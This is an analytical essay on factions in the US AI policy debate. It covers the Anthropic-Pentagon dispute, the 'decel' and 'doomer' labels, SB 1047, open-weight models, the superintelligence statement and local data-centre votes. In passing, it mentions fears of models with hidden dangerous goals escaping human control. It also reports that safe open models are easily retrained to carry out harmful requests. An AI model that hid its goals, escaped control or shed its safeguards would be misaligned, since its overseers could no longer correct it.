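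Silicon Valley split over this more sharply than over any other issue discussed here. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, supported the designation and said he would have gone further. The investor Keith Rabois also supported the military, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic. Neither Luckey nor Rabois speaks for e/acc, but both want America to build technology much faster.

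Hegseth first threatened to bar military contractors from any business with Anthropic, which might have forced Amazon and Google to sell their shares in it. Ball, who had left the administration by then, called the move "attempted corporate murder" in Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026) and said he could no longer recommend starting an AI company in the United States. He thought the federal government had become the world's most aggressive regulator of AI. The appeals court upheld a narrower exclusion that covers work for the department, but Ball's objection to the motive still applies.

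Other supporters of fast progress made the point more calmly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) asked the court to side with Anthropic because Hegseth had not shown that he followed the required steps, including looking for less intrusive measures. It also urged the judges to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers. Ball, the Institute for Progress and the Roots of Progress Institute joined in supporting Anthropic. They argued that officials, too, should have to obey general rules. This is closer to Postrel's view than either Luckey's position or Anthropic's own enthusiasm for regulation.

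Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that most people its reporter consulted in Silicon Valley thought, even if they disagreed with Anthropic's terms, that companies should be free to set the terms of their government contracts without fear of punishment. The article adds that using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic sell without restrictions would have made more sense than calling it a risk. A dynamist should find compulsion worse than exclusion, because it takes away the company's right to refuse, whereas an excluded company can still look for other customers.

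### High-skilled immigration

Immigration had divided Trump's supporters along different lines before he took office. Krishnan had once called for ending per-country limits on green cards, and his appointment in December 2024 set off a furious argument about H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners. The nationalist Steve Bannon wanted to abolish the visas. Musk and Sacks defended Krishnan, and almost every prominent accelerationist who spoke up sided with them. Trump said at the time that he liked the H-1B programme.

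Nine months later he put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator and had added "e/acc" to his name on Twitter, said it would cripple start-ups and help foreign cities attract their founders. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Huang both spoke favourably of the change. That split is roughly what Postrel would predict, because Nvidia can afford $100,000 for an engineer and a company with four employees can't. Accelerationists readily make a similar argument against proposals for AI licences, which big firms also cope with better than small ones.

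Andreessen had moved further from open borders for talent. In private messages that leaked in July 2025, he complained that immigration and diversity programmes had together shut the children of Trump's voters out of good universities and jobs. The complaint may be sincere and even partly right, but it treats university places as a fixed stock to be shared out fairly, whereas his manifesto says that markets make the stock grow.

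In the 2026 dispute over Anthropic, people who wanted faster technology disagreed with one another about how much power the Pentagon should have over a supplier, whereas accelerationists had mostly stood together against nationalists in the 2024 argument over visas. The Action Plan recommends training American electricians and exporting American chips, but it does not address admitting the foreign researchers who do much of the work in American laboratories. Sacks put his name to this plan for global dominance, which shows only that he was willing to accept the omission.

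## How the labels "decel" and "doomer" work

Accelerationists who disagree about visas and the Pentagon use the same two names for their opponents. A "decel" wants to slow AI down, and a "doomer" thinks it may well destroy humanity. Like Postrel's categories, these labels classify people by their attitude to the future, but they give much less information than hers about what those people want.

### Where the words came from

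The full word "decelerationist" is older than the current AI debate. Wiktionary's entry quotes a 2014 book by Jason M. Adams, who used it for followers of E. F. Schumacher and of Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer known as a neo-Luddite. These followers believed that slower, more local living would make national and global economic structures irrelevant. Postrel uses Schumacher as an example of a reactionary, so at that point "decelerationist" meant roughly what she means by "reactionary".

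The founders of e/acc at first used longer phrases than "decel" and "doomer". Verdon announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he and bayeslord published that July, argues against "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". A story carried by NBC Chicago dates the debate "known within tech circles as e/acc vs. decels" to 2021, which is probably too early, at least for the names.

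People online were already using "doomer" for fatalists about climate change before it was applied to AI. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the word sounds like "boomer", as in "OK boomer", a phrase for dismissing old people's opinions. In April 2023 the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt used "doomer" in the AI debate in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. One of the people she mocked was Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had once listed the guns, gold and gas masks he kept in case of a catastrophe. In November 2023, accelerationists were defending Altman as a victim of the doomers.

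By October 2023, "decel" was common enough that the economics writer Noah Smith defined it, in Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, as a "derogatory slang word used by the e/acc community". Andreessen published his manifesto the same month. In 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, a critic who said they loved technologies such as hammers and indoor plumbing accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man, and expected to be called a decel anyway.

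### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 without explaining clearly why, and people online used the labels to explain it themselves. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, collected some of that weekend's posts. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" and shared a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, who runs a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "Doomer people" that they had wasted their chance on a "ridiculous stunt" and that everyone was now ready to expel them from polite company. Verdon replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He also used the labels to judge who should run a company, advising his readers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined" (EA stands for effective altruism).

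The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* gave the same explanation in its headline. The explanation had some basis, since some of the directors had ties to effective altruism. But Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the board appointed, wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", as Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* reported. Ilya Sutskever, the director many people thought led the safety side, said he regretted his part in the firing and signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Toner, another director, later said the board had stopped trusting what Altman told them.

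The two-sided story also missed that some people called doomers or decels wanted to build AI. Lichtenberg wrote that Elon Musk "surprisingly" led the doomers, though Musk had founded an AI company that year. On 20 November, TechCrunch wrote that decels often work in technology and still want to build new AI, only more carefully. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) later used that passage to illustrate "decel".

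### From Sacramento to the White House

In 2024 the labels moved from disputes over company boards to disputes over legislation. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan of Y Combinator replied "EA just doing EA things" to a posted list of groups linked to effective altruism that supported SB 1047, California's bill on the most expensive AI models. An article on the bill, *AI's future hangs in the balance with California law*, described AI as having been split for years between "accel and decel". In August, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* attributed the bill to "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of its co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety.

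In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to the forecast that the leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave its rivals behind. The best models had instead turned out to have similar abilities, which was a reasonable argument against that forecast. But MIRI's main worry is that developers can't find and remove a dangerous goal from a model, which could be just as true with five leading companies as with one. By attributing the failed forecast to doomers, Sacks made it count against people who had never relied on it.

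"Decel" was also used against the people who had popularised it. After Trump returned to office with accelerationists' support, 404 Media ran the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

### One question about speed

"Decel" reduces many disagreements to the question of how fast technology should advance. Smith's essay shows how many different groups the label can lump together. He applies it to opponents of mRNA vaccines, opponents of solar power and critics of AI. The AI critics he mentions include "woke" people who denounce AI as racist, online rationalists who fear it will kill everyone, and the much larger number of people who are afraid for their jobs.

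These people want very different things. A person who refuses a vaccine may not care whether the neighbours take it. Republicans in Texas were trying to subsidise an established industry, fossil fuel plants, to protect it from competition with cheap solar power. A rationalist may want a treaty, and a frightened office worker may want only to keep a salary. Smith concedes that most decels wouldn't describe themselves that way, but says that their attitudes "end up working in that direction". One of his readers agreed with him about most technologies but thought AI was different, so the label fits that reader on little besides AI.

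Nor do people who use the word agree about what it means. Cambridge Dictionary defines a decel as someone who thinks AI and other technologies are developing so fast that they will probably cause serious problems, and who wants to slow them deliberately. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, instead explains decels as people who want economic growth to stop or reverse, and mentions a variant, "safetycels". (Both words happen to end like "incel", which can't have hurt their popularity as insults.)

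Some of the people called decels reply that they care more about direction than speed. One of them writes in the blog post *e/acc towards what?* that the idea that they want less acceleration "couldn't be further from the truth". Luccioni and LaCroix, who favour small models for climate science over giant chatbots, could give the same reply.

### From a probability to a personality

"Doomer" starts from a belief about how likely a catastrophe is and turns it into a kind of person. *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three beliefs that the word can refer to:

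1. Extinction caused by AI is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. Many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies think this.
2. Extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to avoid, which is the view of Yudkowsky and others at MIRI.
3. Extinction is inevitable and there is no point in resisting. Few people who worry about AI think this, though it is closest to what "doomer" means in arguments about the climate.

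The Effective Altruism Forum post describes similar confusion. Its writer had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80 per cent, but a few people at a party gave several other definitions. During the OpenAI crisis, Shear posted a chart in which a doomer is someone who wants to "slow down capabilities research". This definition describes a policy preference and doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe.

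An estimate of extinction risk is easy to confuse with a policy position, but neither determines the other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may find that intolerable and want a worldwide halt, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent may oppose a halt because the most careful developers would obey it and the least careful would not. Calling both of them doomers hides their risk estimates and the policies they support, which a legislator would need to know.

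The forum post focuses more on how the word affects the people it describes. A person can put the risk from AI at 30 per cent in January and 10 per cent in June without embarrassment, because evidence is supposed to change an estimate. Someone who has become "a doomer", with doomer friends and non-doomer opponents, finds this harder, since changing the number now looks like changing sides. The post quotes the investor Paul Graham's advice to let as few things as possible into one's identity, and suggests longer phrases that state a person's view. It also offers "AI pessimist" as a short alternative. That label isn't much better, because it also fits Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are deeply pessimistic about AI but dismiss predictions of extinction.

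### Answering the author instead of the argument

C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what made them so silly. The labels "decel" and "doomer" make this easy, since people can put a decel's views down to resentment or fear of change and a doomer's down to temperament. *Effective obfuscation*, a Citation Needed essay on e/acc, describes the movement's followers as brushing aside the risks that people with these labels identify.

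Tan's reply about SB 1047 is the clearest case, because it identifies who supported the bill but doesn't object to anything in it. The article in *From the New World* does quote Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's objections that the bill had little evidence behind it and used arbitrary thresholds. But it quickly moves on to the beliefs of the co-sponsor's donors, which it treats as enough to discredit the bill.

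Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* used the label alongside substantive arguments. Ball wrote that legislators had turned to "doomers" because nobody else had offered to advise them, and that a well-funded network of non-profits had become an "echo chamber". He also argued that making developers liable for crimes other people commit with their models would gradually end the open release of the most advanced ones. He pointed out that Hendrycks, whose group co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that might sell services to firms trying to comply with it. Hendrycks had by then announced that he would divest.

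Ball's information about money is relevant because a conflict of interest is a good reason to check what someone says, but it can't settle whether liability would stop developers from releasing open models. A simple test for any of these texts is to delete the label and see what is left. Doing so leaves Ball's argument about open models but nothing of Tan's reply.

### "A form of murder"

"Decel" and "doomer" make an opponent sound timid or gloomy. Andreessen goes further in his manifesto and in effect accuses opponents of killing people, calling preventable deaths from delayed AI "a form of murder." That accusation is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same manifesto that his enemies are not bad people.

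Andreessen argues that AI will save lives, that slowing it will therefore cause deaths, and that whoever slows it is responsible for those deaths. The first two steps are plausible, but the third treats an uncertain effect on people nobody can name as an intentional killing. By the same reasoning, if a company released a medical AI too early and it killed patients whom another month of testing would have saved, the company's investors would be murderers too. *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* comes close to making this reverse argument. It argues that a technology as powerful as accelerationists describe will kill a great many people even if things go well, so anyone who promotes it without much thought for the consequences implicitly approves of those deaths. Both arguments consider the deaths from one policy but ignore the deaths from the other.

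Opponents have also broadened Andreessen's claim. He wrote in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", but 404 Media's headline said he called *regulation* murder. A law that requires a company to publish its safety framework may not slow the company at all. Both his critics and his admirers tend to overlook this difference between regulation and deceleration.

### What Postrel's categories keep

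In everyday use, Paul Kingsnorth, MIRI and the Californian legislators who passed SB 53 could all be called "decels". Yet Kingsnorth has a reactionary ideal that he doesn't want to enforce, MIRI's proposed treaty is technocratic, and SB 53, a disclosure law, is mostly dynamist. "Decel" means only that someone wanted something to be slower or more careful, so it doesn't distinguish technocrats from reactionaries or bans from disclosure rules.

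"Decel" also leaves out technocrats who want technology to advance quickly. Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear power stations and the government's stake in Intel both put officials in charge of the result, but neither was meant to slow technology down. "Doomer" doesn't match any of Postrel's categories. Toner takes the risk of extinction seriously enough to count as a doomer in the weakest sense, but most of the policies she recommends are dynamist.

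Postrel's own terms can also become insults. "Stasist" has always been unflattering, and a careless writer could call any critic of AI a "reactionary". But her categories have an advantage, which is that people can check whether they apply. Even bitter opponents can read a bill and see whether it requires a company to get permission before training a model.

### The case for the words

People who use these labels can reply that the labels name something real. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give the most careful version of this defence in their 2024 primer, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They accept that algorithms can do serious harm and that many critics discuss the dangers calmly. They object to a style of argument that frightens the public and politicians into extreme measures and crowds out more sober discussion. They say the press rewards this style because outlets try to outdo each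 other's headlines. *Time* advertised its June 2023 cover story on AI with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY".

The primer lists signs of a technopanic in a text. One is quasi-religious talk of godlike machines and the end times. Another is repeated use of films like *The Terminator*, with some sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the machines. A third is a demand for sweeping controls, perhaps including surveillance of researchers or military action, and a fourth is silence about the drawbacks of such measures. Judging a text by these signs is fairer than labeling a whole person a "doomer".

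"Doomer" is a fair description of Yudkowsky, whose writing supplies much of the evidence for the label. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips and to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A year earlier, he wrote that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but a colleague confirmed that he meant it.

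The primer's fourth sign fits Yudkowsky less well, because he openly stated a horrifying trade-off when he wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. The list of examples also includes Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs*, who wanted to put AI "in a deep freeze". Cuenco proposed permanently banning advanced AI from many industries to protect people's economic security, under national codes that would be "politically difficult to loosen". That is about as stasist as a proposal can be, because it deliberately makes the rules hard to change. Cuenco's case for a ban would remain even if AI were perfectly safe, whereas Yudkowsky's depends on his belief that AI will kill everyone. The label "technopanic" groups the two men by their tone, just as "decel" groups them by how fast they want AI to develop.

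A more practical defence is that a movement that spends millions of dollars on politics must expect other people to give it a name. Safety advocates haven't agreed on one for themselves that excludes people who work on bias or privacy. This explains why a label exists, but it doesn't justify choosing one that sounds like a joke about old people.

### The dial of progress

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz offered a more charitable explanation of why clever people argue this way. Recent essays on AI risk by Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen puzzled him because their arguments seemed to him far below their usual standard. He thought they believed public debate can't handle nuance. In this view, society has a single dial of progress. Turning it up lets people build houses and power stations and do science without asking permission, and turning it down gives more people a veto over everything. Any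 warning about AI, however narrow, turns the whole dial down, so the responsible thing is to cheer for progress and not worry much about whether each argument is sound.

He used Covid as a comparison. The best policy would have weighed each measure separately, but people mostly fought over whether to do more or less. Some nuance got through, for instance on masks and outdoor gatherings, because enough people were willing to support the sensible version of a rule and oppose the stupid one.

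Mowshowitz thought the theory was partly true and said he would turn such a dial up a long way, even if it included AI. He would rather have two dials, one for AI and one for everything else, which is roughly what Shear says he wants. If houses and energy were plentiful, Mowshowitz argued, people would feel less need to stake all their hopes on AI and would be more willing to be careful with it.

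The theory explains "decel" well, since the word names someone at the wrong end of the dial. It also shows how using the label can make it true. In August 2024 Wiener softened SB 1047 considerably. From the New World admitted that the bill had improved in some ways, then said it had gone from "nuking silicon valley thrice, to only nuking it twice". Its criticism of one amendment was fair, because a new board took over some of the functions of the abolished Frontier Model Division. But if legislators get much the same abuse for a mild bill as for a harsh one, they have less reason to write the mild one. Advocates who expect the label whatever they propose may as well ask for a ban, and then accelerationists are right to think that every proposal leads to one.

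### Reclaimed names and counter-labels

Some targets of these labels have adopted them. In August 2023, three months before OpenAI's board chose him, Shear answered a user who had called doomerism "primitive". "I'm a doomer," he wrote, and "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. He compared that attempt to a spiked pit on the road to progress and said that avoiding it had nothing to do with wanting a primitive life, in effect denying that he was a reactionary. He wanted to slow AI research from a speed of 10 to 1 or 2, with 0 being a pause.

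The joke came across poorly when Vice reported Shear's appointment. The headline included "I'm a Doomer" and said he wanted to slow AI down, but the article didn't mention his enthusiasm for all other technology until several paragraphs later. The Effective Altruism Forum post acknowledges that reclaiming a name can remove its sting, citing rationalists who call themselves "rats", but warns that a friendly label still turns an estimate into an identity.

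Critics of accelerationism have their own labels. A University of Edinburgh article on the OpenAI crisis set "doomers" against "boomers" and described the British government as "in the thrall of the doomers". Gebru and Torres's label TESCREAL covers both sides. Shear called e/acc a movement that "rejects reality". *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* has a harsher title, though its writer would choose the accelerationists over the doomers every time.

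"Accelerationist" can be used in the same way as "decel". Ball complained that Wiener dismissed the opponents of SB 1047 as a loud minority of billionaire accelerationists, when they included Nancy Pelosi and hundreds of academic researchers. Ball was right, but his own article calls the other side doomers throughout. Cambridge Dictionary describes e/acc as the view that technology should develop "without any restrictions", which is wrong about Verdon, who wants developers to be liable for the damage their systems do.

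### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a series of posts warning about AI. The posts had 173 million views by 25 September, when *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described the campaign that followed. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Others involved linking AI safety to the "woke left" or criticising METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. All nine had been in use for a while, and all became much more frequent after the resignation.

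Many of the posts came from people and groups with an interest in the outcome, including Andreessen's firm, industry-backed political groups, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a hoax.

Johnston shows that these accounts were pushing the same message at the same time, but not that anyone was directing them. A warning with 173 million views would provoke a burst of angry replies even without coordination. He also looked for accounts promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show how common such views were among everyone else. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and that safety groups are also well funded and campaign hard. One of the nine lines of attack he lists is the claim that existing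 liability law can replace new regulation. Thierer and Verdon have made a similar argument for years, and listing it beside "doomer cult" treats a policy position as an insult.

A count of tweets doesn't measure whether the labels persuade anybody. Johnston thinks the effort is working, and points to the White House's part in it. But he also cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. The poll didn't test the labels, so they may mostly reassure people who already agree with them.

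"Doomer" had meanwhile become ordinary enough for a news agency to use as a heading. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP article from mid-September, presents Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Yudkowsky as doomers, without quotation marks or any suggestion of an insult. The label therefore covers both Amodei, whose company sells some of the most capable models in the world, and Yudkowsky, whose institute wants a treaty that would stop anyone from building better ones. AFP puts Altman's OpenAI in a cautious middle group, although Altman and Amodei both said that month that they supported being able to pace frontier AI.

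## Do the categories sort camps or only proposals?

Journalists and academics have divided the AI debate in several ways, no two of which match. AFP's division has doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. Postrel's categories are an alternative, and so far they have fitted proposals better than people. For example, safety advocates have supported both MIRI's technocratic treaty and the mostly dynamist SB 53. Another division might fit people better if it captured differences between them that Postrel ignores.

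### Other maps of the debate

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, represented people worried about extinction; Andreessen's manifesto represented accelerationists; and DAIR's research philosophy represented critics of present harm. For each text, they asked what future its writers expect or want, who wins and loses in it, what part science and technology play, and how much power people still have to change course.

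The three texts differ widely on the future, on winners and losers, and on science. MIRI's researchers fear that superintelligence would displace humanity, so even the government or company that built it would hold its advantage only briefly. Andreessen expects abundance and credits entrepreneurs and engineers for it. DAIR's researchers want technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, and only they treat deciding not to build something as a worthwhile result.

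The surprise was in how the texts treat people's power to change course. Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three deterministic. In their reading, MIRI thinks disaster is almost certain unless governments create a global off switch, Andreessen thinks markets and technology are the only way to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to reproduce present inequalities unless communities organise against it. Each camp is confident about where AI is heading unless people adopt its remedy.

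Although a dynamist ought to admit to not knowing what comes next, someone could share MIRI's prediction and still want the future to stay open afterwards. The prediction is a forecast, which is different from a plan, just as an engineer who says that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it hasn't decided how the people downstream should live.

Three texts also can't represent three camps, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They deliberately picked manifestos, which people write to convince readers that the moment is urgent, so some of the shared determinism may come from the genre. Toner's essay would have shown people who worry about extinction differently, because she warns against fixing on one outcome. DAIR's booklet is mostly about how researchers should treat the people they study, so it is weak evidence for a theory of where history is going.

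The comparison separates two views that Postrel's categories group together. Andreessen and DAIR both want to disperse decisions, so they look alike on who decides. But Andreessen would give those decisions to buyers, sellers and founders, while DAIR would give them to communities that share the work and the money. Looking only at dispersal makes it hard to explain why the two are opponents.

AFP's map, which eNCA carried, is a single line from fear to enthusiasm. AFP counts Jensen Huang and the computer scientist Yann LeCun among the accelerationists. It puts Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI in the middle, as companies that talk about safety while trying to keep regulation light. Postrel has no category for people who are merely careful about politics, as large companies often are. However, AFP leaves out ethics critics and religious critics, and its middle group had joined accelerationists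 two months earlier, when all four companies signed the same letter on open-weight models as Andreessen's firm and Huang's.

McQue's NPR guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of voices and ideologies. Its illustration shows Gebru, Amodei, Sacks, Hinton, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the nationalist Steve Bannon. Gebru and Bannon both distrust the big AI companies but have very different politics. Postrel deliberately left out such differences because she wanted to explain why people like Buchanan and Rifkin kept ending up on the same side. Such pairings still occur. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen mentions an AI bill on which Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side.

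One could also sort people by what they believe about the facts. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that ethics critics and safety advocates disagree partly because they differ on how likely AI is to escape human control. They also find that both groups think technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough, worry that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later, and support many of the same policies. Sorting by factual beliefs would put the two groups far apart, even though they often want the same laws.

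Some people fall into two categories under any scheme. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two stories about AI, one in which the world must slow down together to keep control and one in which America must outrun China. The stories lead to opposite policies, yet many of the major players want to believe both.

### Six proposals

Proposals are easier to classify than people, because what a proposal would do is usually written down. The table below uses SB 53 as the model for disclosure duties, the House moratorium of 2025 for overriding state law, and the Sanders–Casar bill for a ban on superintelligence. The question of whether a proposal favours expert design or inherited ways of life matters only when the answers to the other questions point towards stasis.

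| Proposal | Is the outcome fixed? | Who decides? | Permission first? | Expert design or inherited way of life? | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No | A public agency | Yes | Expert design | Many safety advocates in 2023; AI Now, in a broader form |
| Disclosure duties | No | Each developer | No | Does not arise | Safety advocates; some ethics critics |
| Open-weight release | No | Each developer, then anyone who downloads the model | No | Does not arise | Most accelerationists; Narayanan and Kapoor; Toner, with a delay for the most advanced models |
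| Overriding state law | No | Congress, for every state | No | Does not arise | Most accelerationists |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Congress, then a federal agency | Nobody could get it | Expert design | MIRI, by treaty; Sanders and Casar; Conti; some religious leaders |
| Local bans on data centres | Yes, within each town | Local voters | Nobody could get it | A bit of both | Residents; environmental campaigners; AI Now, until there are safeguards |

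Disclosure duties and open-weight release count as dynamist, while licensing and the ban on superintelligence count as technocratic. Overriding state law is mixed because it removes permission requirements but gives the decision to one legislature. Local bans are mixed in the opposite way, since many small electorates decide but each forbids something.

Safety advocates appear in four rows, two dynamist and two technocratic, so membership in that camp is a poor guide to which kind of rule someone will support. The label "accelerationist" is a better guide here, since accelerationists are main backers only of open-weight release and overriding state law, neither of which makes developers ask permission. But this choice of proposals makes accelerationists look more consistent than they are. A row for the order on "woke AI" would have shown Sacks, a leading accelerationist, supporting a rule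 under which officials judge whether a model's answers are neutral.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling it from one of Anthropic's models, which means training it on the better model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence.

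The alliances shifted within a week. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two leading American laboratories as opposed to the researchers and start-ups who wanted broad access. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Huang published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed it over the weekend. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), although all three companies make their money from closed models.

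The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 signatories in Microsoft's copy, including Andreessen's firm, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face. They argue that open models strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They think defenders need models of similar ability to those of attackers, who already use advanced AI, and they point out that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They admit that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still reject a ban.

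Amodei also rejected a ban on open models. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access always favours the defender. He feared that someone with a capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while protecting people against it would take years.

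Amodei's plan is narrow but technocratic. He says tests should show whether open models are more dangerous, rather than someone deciding in advance, and in this he sounds like Postrel. However, the tests would come before release, and if models that failed had to stay unreleased, the tests would amount to a licence. He also thinks they would have to apply worldwide, with China's agreement. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, complained that Anthropic's conditions would ban everything that makes open models good. That criticism is unfair to the tests, since Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, but it is stronger against the campaign on distillation.

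Postrel's own rules conflict over distillation. The letter's signatories defend it as part of a long tradition of learning from other people's work, and Toyota learned from Volkswagen's presses in much the same way. But Postrel also wants people to be able to rely on commitments, and a customer who copies a model after promising not to has broken one. The signatories also accept targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, so the two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Their own programme isn't purely dynamist either, since they ask the government to invest in shared datasets and wider access to computing power.

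Open and closed models both allow people to correct mistakes, but in different ways. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for everyone at once and cut off customers who abuse the model. Anyone can study an open model and repair their own copy, but nobody can repair the copies of people who want to keep the fault. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to carry out harmful requests.

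The US government has so far done less than it threatened. In August the White House planned to exempt open models from a voluntary review of advanced AI, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described a response of technical defences, limits on what agencies may buy, and support for American competitors. This response is much more dynamist than using the Entity List would have been, because limits on agency purchases leave everybody else free to use the models.

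The dispute cut across the usual camps. Accelerationists had helped elect the administration whose officials threatened the sanctions, yet Andreessen's firm signed a letter against restrictions. Business interests partly explain this, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone running a model, but they don't explain why OpenAI and Google signed and Anthropic didn't.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a one-sentence statement with a short introduction. The signatories called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

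The best-known signatories came from camps that rarely agree. They included Hinton and his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. The introduction made this easier by listing several fears, among them economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction, so a signatory needed to share only one. Gebru and Bender had less reason to sign, because they think that talk of superintelligence distracts people from real harms.

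The signers of the 2025 statement resemble one of Postrel's stasist coalitions, since they seem to agree only on what to stop. But unlike Buchanan and Rifkin, who each had a particular future in mind, a signer need not have one. Many of the scientists who signed want powerful AI that people can control, and would presumably let developers build it once they knew how.

The four questions can classify only part of the statement. It fixes the outcome until two conditions are met, and during that time nobody could get permission. But it names no agency or treaty and doesn't explain how to measure a consensus or public support. Researchers would probably have to do some work close to superintelligence to learn whether it was safe, and somebody would have to decide who could do that work. One signatory might want an international laboratory to decide, another might want Congress to, and a third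 might hope that nobody ever did the work.

The statement attracted such a wide coalition because it left out most of what the four questions cover. A year later, Sanders and Casar filled in the details with a bill that included an agency, prison terms and a permanent ban, and people who feared superintelligence disagreed about it. A signature on the statement is therefore good evidence of what someone fears, but not of who they think should be in charge.

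### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres. A measure in Wisconsin will require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

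Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the other results by describing them all as bans or halts. Redbud Consulting's vote tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also includes zoning referendums and advisory questions, and several of the Illinois measures and the one in New Jersey were advisory.

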